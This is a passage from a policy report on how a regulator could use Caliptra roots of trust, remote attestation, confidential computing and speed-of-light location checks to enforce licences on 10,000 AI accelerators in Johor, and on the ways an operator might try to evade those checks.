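Caliptra uses one set of registers to record the firmware now running and a second, cumulative set to record the whole sequence of firmware run since the chip was last switched on. The second set is useful because Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart. If version B has a serious flaw, the cumulative registers distinguish a chip that went from A to B to C from one that went directly from A to C. Both now run C, but an attacker may have used the flaw in B to leave something behind on the first chip.

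But these registers lose their contents when the power goes off. An operator could run version B for a month, switch the chip off, start version C and produce a clean record. Measured boot therefore gives the regulator good evidence of how the chip has behaved since its last start, but almost none about the time before that. To learn more, the regulator would have to check frequently or use a counter that survives a restart.

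Another gap is that Caliptra, in its simpler configuration, measures only its own firmware and relies on the surrounding chip to supply measurements of everything else. The specification lists false measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. The maker would have to ensure that the code responsible for those measurements is trustworthy.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

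A measurement is more useful if the chip's signing key depends on it. This is the idea behind DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The chip starts with a device secret, s₀, and derives a new secret for each layer of firmware:

s₁ = K(s₀, H(first firmware))

s₂ = K(s₁, H(main firmware))

K is a one-way function, so knowing s₂ does not reveal s₁. Each layer derives a signing key from its secret and signs a certificate for the next layer's public key. It then passes on the next layer's secret but not its own. The regulator can follow the certificates from the main firmware back to the identity that the maker certified.

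If the operator manages to load main firmware that skips the licence check, its hash is different, so s₂ and the key are different too. Without the approved version's key, the altered firmware cannot sign as that version. Caliptra also mixes in the chip's security state, so opening the debugging port changes the key, and the hardware erases the real secrets before the port opens.

DICE also limits the damage from flaws in the upper layers. If an attacker uses a bug in version B to steal that version's key, the maker can release version C, which has a new key that the attacker cannot compute. The regulator then stops accepting version B's key. This fails if the attacker has s₀, because every later secret is derived from it.

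Because each firmware update changes the key, data encrypted under the old key becomes unreadable unless the chip re-encrypts it beforehand. A licence counter protected this way might be lost in a routine update, which is a reason to keep it in fuses.

### Preventing a return to old firmware

Like a licence counter, firmware is vulnerable to rollback. If version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7 that let operators skip the licence check, an operator who kept a copy of version 7 could reinstall it, because the maker's signature on it is still valid.

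An anti-rollback counter prevents this. Each firmware image carries a security version number in the part its maker signs, and the chip stores a minimum number in fuses. In Caliptra, the chip won't start an image whose number is below the minimum, even if its signature is valid. Since fuses cannot be changed back, raising the minimum from 7 to 8 permanently blocks version 7.

Caliptra's counters must be able to count to at least 64. That would allow about one increase a month for five years, which should be enough if the maker raises a counter only for security fixes.

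The counter does nothing until somebody raises it, and the operator controls when its machines receive updates. A chip that has only run version 7 will keep accepting version 7. The regulator therefore has to require the update before granting something the operator wants, most obviously the next licence. It should also check whether the protection is on, because Caliptra lets a manufacturer disable it with a fuse. Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements, so the regulator could at least see it and refuse to license the chip.

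### Open designs and the accelerators on sale

Caliptra is a block of circuits that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The complete subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptographic hardware and for storing and moving keys. The core should take up less than one square millimetre, so its size is unlikely to be an obstacle on a data-centre GPU.

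Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, and outside firms have reviewed them. This is an advantage for a regulator, because the maker of a proprietary design is often the only party able to explain what a measurement covers. Openness does not prove that a particular factory built the published design faithfully. Caliptra can also require two signatures on its firmware, the maker's and the owner's. In an enforcement scheme, the regulator might hold the second key, although the designers intended that key to give the machine's owner more control.

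OpenTitan began as a separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, was on sale in Chromebooks, and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later that year. Engineers have also adapted parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra. OpenTitan's secure boot supports a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, a sensible precaution because the code that checks the first signature may have to last as long as the chip.

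Google promotes an OpenTitan feature called ownership transfer, which moves away from joint signing and leaves the buyer "in full control" of its own updates. This is attractive to a cloud company that distrusts its suppliers, but it would be a problem in Johor, where the regulator needs to prevent the buyer from having that control.

OpenTitan still has flaws despite public review. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, from the German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests of engineering samples and production chips against a strong attacker. The work led to several hardening measures that will benefit future versions, but changes to the circuits cannot reach chips already in use.

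The main accelerators sold in 2025 and 2026 contain a root of trust, though generally a proprietary one. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that both generations have a root of trust on the chip and an identity key in fuses, and that they start only firmware that Nvidia has signed. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, also has a root of trust. AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture describes support for a standard protocol for reporting the GPU's identity and firmware, but does not mention Caliptra.

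It is hard to confirm that any accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early analysis of the project, expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they buy. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, says Caliptra helps build trust in firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" (TPUs are Google's own accelerators), but doesn't specify a generation. Google's data centres may well contain accelerators with Caliptra, but a regulator could not assume that the chips in Johor have it.

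Older chips are more limited. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the V100, and later generations added firmware revocation and protection against induced faults. The on-chip root of trust and measured boot arrived only with Hopper, and no update can add new circuits to earlier chips. If enforcement required a further hardware change, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to reach all leading designs, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

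### Failures and repairs

The first code a chip runs is usually built into its circuits, so neither the operator nor the maker can change it. If this boot code has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can take control before the chip has measured anything, then report the approved hashes while running other code. The regulator might see nothing unusual until a researcher published the flaw or the chips turned up somewhere unexpected.

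In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in the Nvidia processor inside the Nintendo Switch, a console designed to restrict what its owner can do. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles, but not in those it had already sold. Caliptra reduces the possible damage because even its boot code cannot read the identity key and can only use the hardware to sign with it. A compromised chip could still sign false reports, but its owner could not copy the key to a laptop. For the Johor chips, the regulator could then only carry out physical inspections, shorten licences, or refuse to license that model, which would also punish an honest operator.

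A stolen firmware-signing key is easier to recover from. The thief can sign firmware that ignores licences, and secure boot will accept it. Measured boot should reveal the theft, because the firmware's hash will not be on the regulator's approved list. A similar theft happened in 2022, when hackers who had broken into Nvidia leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Criminals used them to sign malware, though the certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware.

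To allow recovery from such a theft, Caliptra fixes the hashes of several of the maker's keys in the chip during manufacture. If one key leaks, the maker can revoke it and sign with the next, even on chips already sold. As with the anti-rollback counter, though, the revocation has to reach the chip, and an operator with the stolen key will try to block it.

If the thief instead steals the key that certifies new chips, they can give convincing certificates to imitation chips. The registry would expose the imitations, because their public keys would not be among the 10,000 it lists. The genuine chips' keys would still be safe, so the regulator could issue new certificates for the public keys it already had on record. This is probably the best practical reason to keep a registry and not rely on certificates alone.

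A chip may be uncertified because of an innocent factory error. It would fail its first check, and the manufacturer could certify it later, but only after someone had confirmed in person that the request came from that chip. A chip that leaves the factory before anyone has programmed its fuses is more worrying. In Caliptra's unprovisioned state, the debugging port is open and the chip does not require the firmware's signing key to match the manufacturer's. A thief could run modified firmware on it without breaking any cryptography. The chip would never appear in the regulator's reports, and no remote message could repair it. The manufacturer would have to prevent the theft by accounting for every chip on the production line, including the rejects.

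## Having an accelerator prove its state to a distant verifier

By the time accelerator 4,117 is running in Johor, it has a private key whose matching public key is in the regulator's registry, and its registers record its firmware. Remote attestation reports the chip's identity and firmware to the regulator in Washington. Every message passes through the operator's computers and network, so the protocol has to work even if the operator tries to alter the messages.

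The 2015 paper that Sastry et al. cited compared TEEs built on Arm TrustZone, which could not prove its state to a distant verifier unaided. Ménétrey, Göttel et al. (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, found that TrustZone still had no attestation mechanism of its own, and that the protocols researchers had proposed for it needed extra hardware. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since 2023 and are probably the closest product on sale to what the Johor scheme needs.

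### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) defines the standard vocabulary. An attester is a device that produces signed evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result, which a relying party uses to make a decision, such as whether to send the device confidential data. The manufacturer is usually both the endorser, which vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, and the reference value provider, which publishes the hashes that genuine firmware should have.

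For the Johor chips, the regulator would be the relying party, but the choice of verifier is less obvious. Nvidia launched a verification service in July 2023, initially for the H100. Intel runs a similar service that checks the evidence from its own processors but passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia may therefore make the chip, issue its certificates, publish the reference values and check the evidence. This matters little to a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a regulator checking on Nvidia's sales might prefer to run its own verifier. Nvidia's published software makes that possible, although the regulator would still depend on Nvidia for certificates and reference values.

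Evidence can also reach the verifier by different routes. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, the operator would send the evidence to the verifier, get back a signed result and present that to the regulator, as a traveller presents a passport. In their background-check model, the regulator would receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier. This model seems better for enforcement because the regulator keeps the original evidence and can re-examine it if someone later discovers a flaw in the firmware.

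### One exchange with accelerator 4,117

Inside the server, the computer and the GPU communicate through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating a device, requesting its measurements and agreeing on encryption keys. The driver, the software through which the computer operates the GPU, makes the requests and the GPU responds. Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of the process on an H100. With the regulator as verifier, it would go roughly as follows:

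1. Nonce. The regulator sends a new random number to the server in Johor. The driver passes it to the GPU with a request for measurements.
2. Signed report. The GPU returns the nonce with 64 measurement records, which hold hashes of components such as firmware and settings. It adds a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions, and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. Certificate chain. The server supplies five certificates, which link the attestation key to the chip's identity key and then, through Nvidia's intermediate authorities, to Nvidia's root certificate. The operator might have tampered with the driver that supplies the root certificate, so the regulator substitutes its own copy.
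4. Revocation check. The regulator asks Nvidia's online service whether each certificate is still good. This request has its own nonce, so nobody can answer it with a recording from before a revocation.
5. Comparison. The regulator reads the version numbers in the report and downloads the matching reference manifests, which are lists of approved hashes signed by Nvidia. It checks the signatures on the lists and compares the hashes with those in the report.
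6. Decision. The regulator applies its own policy to the results, for example by accepting only chips in its registry that have debugging switched off.

A replayed or forged report would fail these checks, but old firmware with a known flaw could pass the first five steps. Nvidia keeps separate reference values for each firmware version, so a chip running outdated firmware can still match the values for its version. The regulator's policy therefore has to set a minimum version.

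The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the regulator asked for it. The values in the report may be older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Boot measurements, for example, date from the last start. Birkholz and colleagues also describe two alternatives to nonces. A timestamp requires a trustworthy clock, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. An epoch identifier is a value that someone periodically sends to every device, which saves the verifier from keeping a record of each nonce. The regulator has little reason to use either alternative, since recording 10,000 nonces is easy.

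The regulator also has to know which chip answered. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a signing scheme for Intel's older SGX technology that identified only the group a processor belonged to. This protected users' privacy, but with such a scheme one accelerator could answer for all 10,000.

### How the H100 protects the connection

The H100's confidential computing depends on a TEE in the server's main processor. The customer runs Nvidia's driver inside a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates from the rest of the server.

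According to Gu and colleagues, three small processors on the GPU handle most of its security tasks. The Foundation Security Processor checks early firmware. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU's resources and answers the driver's SPDM requests. SEC2, which has exclusive access to the chip's identity key, appears to set up the protected memory and produce the attestation report. Descriptions by Nvidia's engineers and in its patents differ on which processor performs some of these tasks, but this matters little for security because all three are inside the trusted boundary.

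The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GPU System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared staging buffer. The GPU reads the data, checks it and decrypts it into protected memory. A value that changes with each message prevents anyone from replaying old messages.

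A firewall also blocks most of the host computer's access to the GPU's controls. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte control space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned other values, and Nvidia has not published documentation explaining all of them.

They also found weaknesses in the connection. The contents of the driver's commands are encrypted, but much of the accompanying information is not, so an attacker who controls the host can read it. The attacker can also change the pointers that keep the queue in order, which might cause commands to be repeated, reordered or lost. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia. A licence message sent by the same route would need its own protection against repetition and loss.

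Nvidia's attestation also does not check the driver itself, even though the report includes "driver" measurements. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a developer describes loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explains that the measurements refer to firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver has to be verified through the main processor's attestation.

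A regulator relying on the driver would therefore need a joint report from both processors. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a format that combines the results for the processor, the virtual machine and its GPUs. Under the draft, the relying party releases secrets only if every component is trustworthy and the verifier has established that they belong together. The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU afterwards, because the result is valid only for the moment when the verifier collected the evidence.

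### Blackwell and Rubin

Large AI models need many GPUs, but the H100's first confidential-computing software allowed only one per virtual machine. A later mode allowed several, but to preserve performance it did not encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell, unlike the H100, also encrypts the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, but the paper did not test a Blackwell chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also write that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their more detailed list of what is encrypted omits the memory. They measured only performance and took the security as given. Neither paper settles whether Blackwell encrypts this memory, which matters to a regulator worried about physical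 probing.

Nvidia also planned to let the GPU access a virtual machine's private memory without the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell still used the buffer as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for encrypting the link between processor and GPU.

Nvidia says its Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack. One such rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among these chips. Cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing include Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. But Gu and colleagues' security analysis covers only the H100, and there is much less independent evidence about the newer systems' security.

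### What confidential computing costs

Estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%, depending mostly on the workload and software. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs:

| Work on Blackwell | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
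| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running models with unsuitable standard settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations run at the same speed with protection as without it. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because each instruction to start work on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. With the instructions combined into one, protection made the step only 1.04 times as long. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

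*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote the paper, work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small delays, but their controlled comparisons and explanation of the causes make the results fairly convincing. The delays were measured on an older chip, so they do not contradict the Blackwell results.

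If every Johor chip trained models with protection on and lost 10–13% of its throughput, the 10,000 accelerators would do the work of about 8,700 to 9,000 without it. The loss could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

The regulator might be able to avoid most of this slowdown, because it mainly needs a signed report, whereas encrypting the transfers protects the customer's data. Kostal and colleagues mention that a GPU can also attest "out of band", over a channel separate from the customer's virtual machine, for checks on infrastructure. Occasional out-of-band reports should have almost no effect on speed.

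### Scoring the chips on the 2015 checklist

The table scores Nvidia's accelerators on the ten questions drawn from the 2015 definition. Most of the evidence concerns the H100. The scores rate these features for remote enforcement, which Nvidia did not design them to provide.

| Question | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation | Separate security processors and a firewall, but no licence checker to isolate | Partly |
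| 2. Authentic code | The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Yes |
| 3. Runtime integrity | Encrypted commands, but the host can disturb their order, and nothing checks programs as they run | Partly |
| 4. Confidential storage | A unique identity key that only one security processor can use | Yes, against software attacks |
| 5. Fresh storage | Protection against replayed data and some old firmware, but no licence counter | Partly |
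| 6. Scheduling | Whoever controls the host can stop the GPU at will | No |
| 7. Communication | The driver's interface has 1,588 types of command | No |
| 8. Trusted input and output | A protected link to the main processor, but no known protected path to a clock or tamper sensors | Mostly no |
| 9. Attestation | Fresh signed reports, but Nvidia supplies the reference hashes | Mostly yes |
| 10. Tamper resistance | Opening the package to probe the chip is outside the threat model | No |

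The score for tamper resistance is low, although *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes TEEs as preventing tampering even by the hardware's physical owner. Gu and colleagues describe a narrower threat model that excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Attacks on the memory of the server's main processor can also undermine the joint report. Blackwell and Rubin mainly extend encryption and attestation to more of the machine, which helps with runtime integrity but not with scheduling or tamper resistance.

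Other manufacturers seem to be behind. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that Nvidia's was the only accelerator TEE entering the market on a large scale, which would exclude AMD, Google and the Chinese makers at that time. AMD's newer MI455X has a root of trust and a standard reporting protocol, so it satisfies at least part of the second and ninth items, and any Google TPUs that contain Caliptra may do so too. A regulator could not count on getting the same evidence from every brand of accelerator.

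### Reference values nobody else can reproduce

The IETF describes a public service that lists Nvidia's reference values for its GPU drivers and firmware, network cards and switches. A regulator can use these values to confirm that an accelerator runs firmware released by Nvidia. To learn what that firmware does, the regulator's experts would have to rebuild it from the source code and get the same hash. If the rebuilt firmware differs by even one bit, they cannot tell from the hash whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a back door.

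*They don't care about this* tested how often outsiders can rebuild software that runs in TEEs on main processors and get the right hash. Of the 115 projects the researchers collected, 88 lacked source code, a reference to compare with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and compiled 25. Seven produced the right hash using only public instructions, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing details. In total, 10 of the 115 projects, or about 9%, were reproducible.

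Many of the obstacles to reproducing builds were mundane. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, produced the right hash only when the researchers used the same folder path as the original build. The instructions for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, specified Ubuntu 22.04, but its developers had built the release on Debian 11. Two other projects created a new security certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Tools that keep the build environment constant seem to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects using them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. The numbers are small, though, and better-organised teams may be more likely to choose such tools. Most of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed did not treat reproducibility as a priority.

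Accelerator firmware is in a worse position than most of these projects because its source code is closed. Nvidia has published the source of its main driver, but the GPU's report does not check that driver. The report covers firmware that Nvidia distributes only in compiled form.

Nvidia could show the source code to the regulator's experts and let them watch or repeat the build. *They don't care about this* also describes a proposal for "attestable builds", in which a TEE compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the resulting hash. The regulator would have to trust that TEE but would not need to repeat the build. For the Johor chips, this work would be needed only once per firmware release, so it seems manageable if Nvidia cooperates.

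### What a valid report leaves unproved

Nvidia says GPU attestation is meant to show that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what its verifier can report, including the model, a device identifier, the firmware versions, whether the nonce and measurements matched, and whether debugging is on. The list has no entry for the GPU's owner, its location or the customer's work.

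Ownership can change without affecting any of these values. If the operator sells the chip to a shell company, the chip's key and firmware stay the same, and the regulator's registry is wrong until somebody reports the sale.

The operator could hide the chip's location just as easily. It could move the chip to another country and leave a server in Johor to forward the regulator's nonces to it. The chip would sign them with the correct key, so its replies would pass the registry's check. Detecting the move requires a separate check, such as timing the replies.

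The report also says little about what the chip computes after it starts. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, most of whom work at Nvidia, write that GPU attestation is limited to checks when code loads and gives no guarantees about what happens as it runs. They describe two ways in which this matters:

- An attacker can exploit a programming error in a GPU program to redirect it while it runs. The loaded code is unmodified, so its hash is still correct.
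- An attacker can make the main processor send the GPU a different program from the intended one. If both programs are legitimate, checking the hash of each reveals nothing wrong.

WarpGuard addresses these attacks by recording the path a program takes on both processors and which GPU programs the main processor starts. A verifier compares the record with a map of permitted paths. The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and detected the attacks with what its designers call moderate overheads. But it depends on the operating system and the driver being trustworthy, and the Johor operator might control them. It also checks only whether a known program ran as intended, while the regulator may want to know whether an unknown program is training a prohibited model.

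Attestation can be more useful if the parties agree on the software beforehand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that two countries could evaluate an AI model in GPU TEEs that run only code both have approved, without either side seeing the other's secrets. This would be much harder in a commercial data centre, where customers constantly bring new code. Confidential computing may even reduce what a regulator can observe. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia disables detailed performance profiling in this mode because the measurements could leak customers' secrets.

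### From one chip to a cluster

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine made of several attesters a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which each module produces its own evidence. A lead module collects the modules' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router and sends everything to the verifier. A server with eight GPUs could work the same way.

Nvidia's verification service already returns a result for each GPU and switch in a group, along with an overall result. It can also report the connections between each GPU and the switches, so the verifier may learn how the GPUs in a machine are wired together. But a collection of valid reports does not prove that the components form one machine. An operator could present valid evidence from one GPU while the work runs on another. In a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that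 the industry still has to solve the problem of binding components together to prevent such relay and substitution attacks. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

Attesting a whole rack would simplify the Johor regulator's task but not complete it. At 72 to a rack, the 10,000 accelerators would need 139 racks. Even if each rack proved its contents perfectly, the regulator would have 139 separate statements and no evidence of whether the racks were working together over the ordinary data-centre network. Reference values for network cards let a verifier check the cards' firmware, but they do not show how much data passes between the racks or why.

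### When no report arrives

If an accelerator stops reporting, the regulator cannot tell why. The chip may have failed, the operator may have switched it off for repairs, or the network may be down. Nvidia's revocation service may be unavailable, in which case thousands of chips would fail the check together. The operator may keep the cluster off the internet (an "air gap") to protect sensitive work. The chip may also be on its way to another country.

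Suppose 1% of the Johor chips are out of service on an average day. The regulator would expect about 100 missing reports, and 20 stolen chips might not stand out. Tracking individual chips would help, because most repaired chips return to service and stolen ones probably do not. The regulator could ask to inspect any chip that had not reported for more than, say, two weeks. An air-gapped operator could carry nonces and reports in and out on a storage device, although the replies would be slower. These rules would narrow the possible reasons for a missing report, but a smuggler would still have up to two weeks before an inspection.

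A bad report doesn't stop the chip either. Lindenmeier and colleagues say their own system records and reports what a program did, and the verifier decides whether to halt anything. In Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, the relying party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory result. But a regulator in Washington could then refuse the Johor operator only future sales, support or updates.

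Birkholz and colleagues describe one arrangement in which attestation does lead directly to action. Some malware takes control of a device and prevents it from restarting to install updates. As a defence, a protected timer inside the device forces a restart unless fresh attestation results arrive regularly. Cutting the network connection therefore triggers the restart instead of preventing it.

An accelerator could use a similar timer to stop or slow itself. On the H100, such a control might fit at the existing step where the user moves the GPU into a "ready" state after successful attestation. At present the user decides whether to take that step, and can also leave confidential computing off. For enforcement, the chip would have to stay out of the ready state until it received permission that its owner could not forge.

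## Checking where a chip is

A signed report shows which accelerator answered, but not where it is. The regulator can estimate where accelerator 4,117 is by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly enough must be nearby.

### Timing a reply from Singapore

The regulator needs a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. For the Johor chips it could rent one in Singapore, a few tens of kilometres away. One check works like this:

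1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time, t, into a maximum distance, d.

The signal has to travel out and back, so

d ≤ c·t/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond (ms). Each millisecond therefore allows at most 150 km. If the reply takes 5 ms, the chip is within 750 km of the landmark. That circle includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur, but not Jakarta or mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer in under about 17 ms, even if the signal travelled in a straight line through a vacuum. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which raises the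 minimum to about 26 ms.

The chip cannot prepare its answer before it receives the nonce. It also doesn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark times the exchange. Leaving a server in Johor to forward the messages no longer hides a move to Shenzhen, because the messages still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

The same calculation cannot show that the chip is in Johor, because a chip in Singapore or on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam could respond as quickly as one in the right data centre. For the Johor licence, timing can enforce a ban on moving the chip to China much more convincingly than a requirement to keep it in that data centre.

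### What loosens the bound

Signing takes time, and the landmark measures only the total of signing time and travel time. If a signature takes 20 ms, a chip in Johor might answer after 21 ms. That would show only that the chip is within 3,150 km of the landmark, a radius that includes Shenzhen. The regulator can't safely subtract a standard 20 ms, because an owner who found a way to sign in 5 ms could use the other 15 ms to hide up to 2,250 km of distance. A better design would keep the slow signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark could first use signatures to agree on a temporary secret key, and the chip could then answer each timed nonce with a short code that it computes from that key almost instantly.

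Detours have a similar effect. If the operator's internet provider sent traffic for Singapore through Hong Kong, the round trip would cover more than 10,000 km of cable and take over 50 ms. The bound would then be more than 7,500 km, making the check useless. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an anonymous technical outline, warns that some providers route even domestic traffic through other countries, and recommends landmarks with direct connections to the chip owner's provider. To reduce the effect of temporary congestion, it suggests that the landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep only the fastest.

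Keeping only the fastest reply is legitimate because congestion, detours and slow signing can make an honest chip look too far away but cannot make a distant chip look close. The Johor case also leaves plenty of room for delay. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 13 ms. A 10 ms limit would rule out Hainan and still give honest chips in Johor more than 9 ms for signing and ordinary network delays. The Taiwan Strait is much harder because it is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on Taiwan's coast would have to receive a reply in less than 0.9 ms to rule out the opposite shore.

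Some designs convert delay into distance using a calibrated estimate instead of the speed of light. The landmarks measure the delays between one another, and a curve fitted to the results gives the greatest distance a given delay usually represents, with about 95% of the observations below it. This gives a tighter bound, but it assumes that a smuggler's connection is no faster than a normal one. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a smuggler might use dark fibre, which is spare optical cable without the usual congestion and routing delays.

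Suppose that, on the calibration curve, 30 ms means at most 2,000 km. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct cable to Singapore might answer in 27 ms and appear to be within 2,000 km. No cable would help it pass the 10 ms test. Where the geography permits, the regulator should therefore rely on the physical limit and use the calibrated estimate only as extra evidence.

### Satellite positioning and IP addresses

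According to IAPS, satellite positioning with GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But a GPS receiver relies on faint radio signals, and the chip's owner, who controls the room the receiver is in, could fake them. IAPS puts the cost of doing so at as little as $200. Satellite signals also may not reach inside a data centre, so the operator would have to install an antenna. Europe's Galileo satellites send authenticated messages that are harder to forge, although an owner might still record genuine ones in Johor and relay them to a chip elsewhere.

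An IP address, the number that networks use to deliver traffic, is even weaker evidence of a chip's location. Databases link blocks of addresses to places, but an address shows only where a connection appears to enter the internet. A chip anywhere in the world could show a Johor address by sending its traffic through a server there. Nearby mobile-phone masts or wifi routers can locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but this typically requires an antenna on the chip and depends on networks with a poor security record.

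In all these methods, the chip passes on evidence that its owner can fake. When a verifier estimates distance by timing the chip's replies, the owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

### Making sure the chip itself answers

The speed-of-light argument limits how far away the device holding the key can be. Most accelerators cannot run the location protocol, so the server's main processor has to run it for them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that this processor should only relay messages the accelerator has signed, and should never be able to produce them itself. Otherwise the operator could leave the servers' main processors in Johor, sell the accelerators, and still pass every check.

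A chip designer could put the signing step in ordinary software, in firmware or in the circuits. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared all three in a September 2026 report. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a Washington think tank, summarises the comparison. Software is the cheapest option and the least secure. Circuits are the most secure but cannot help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as the compromise. The regulator could in principle require circuits for the 10,000 Johor chips, which the maker has yet to ship, but it would have to wait for a new chip design.

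A key stored in a chip's hardware helps verify the chip's location only while the key stays there. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, that somebody with physical access might extract it. A laptop in Johor with the extracted key could then pose as a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. They propose identifying a GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a key, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is encouraging, but telling a few GPUs apart is much easier than telling apart 10,000 of the same model when some owners are trying to make their GPUs pass for others.

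Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a successful demonstration of the basic method on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, with Google's commercial cloud service providing the landmarks. This is good evidence that existing chips can take part without new circuits. The article gives no accuracy measurements and mentions no attempt to cheat, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler.

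### How many chips to check

The regulator may not need to check every chip. Suppose the operator has secretly sent 100 of the 10,000 accelerators to China. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being one that stayed. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the diverted chips is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 300 checks find at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. Smaller thefts take many more checks:

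| Diverted chips among 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | About 60 |
| 100 | About 300 |
| 20 | About 1,400 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Timed checks cost so little that the regulator could test all 10,000 chips every day. The sampling calculation matters more for inspections, where an inspector has to find a server and read the serial numbers of its chips. It also shows how hard it would be for a firm to keep a large diversion secret. If 100 chips were missing and inspectors checked a fresh sample of 300 each month, the chance that three inspections in a row would miss the diversion is about 1 in 8,000.

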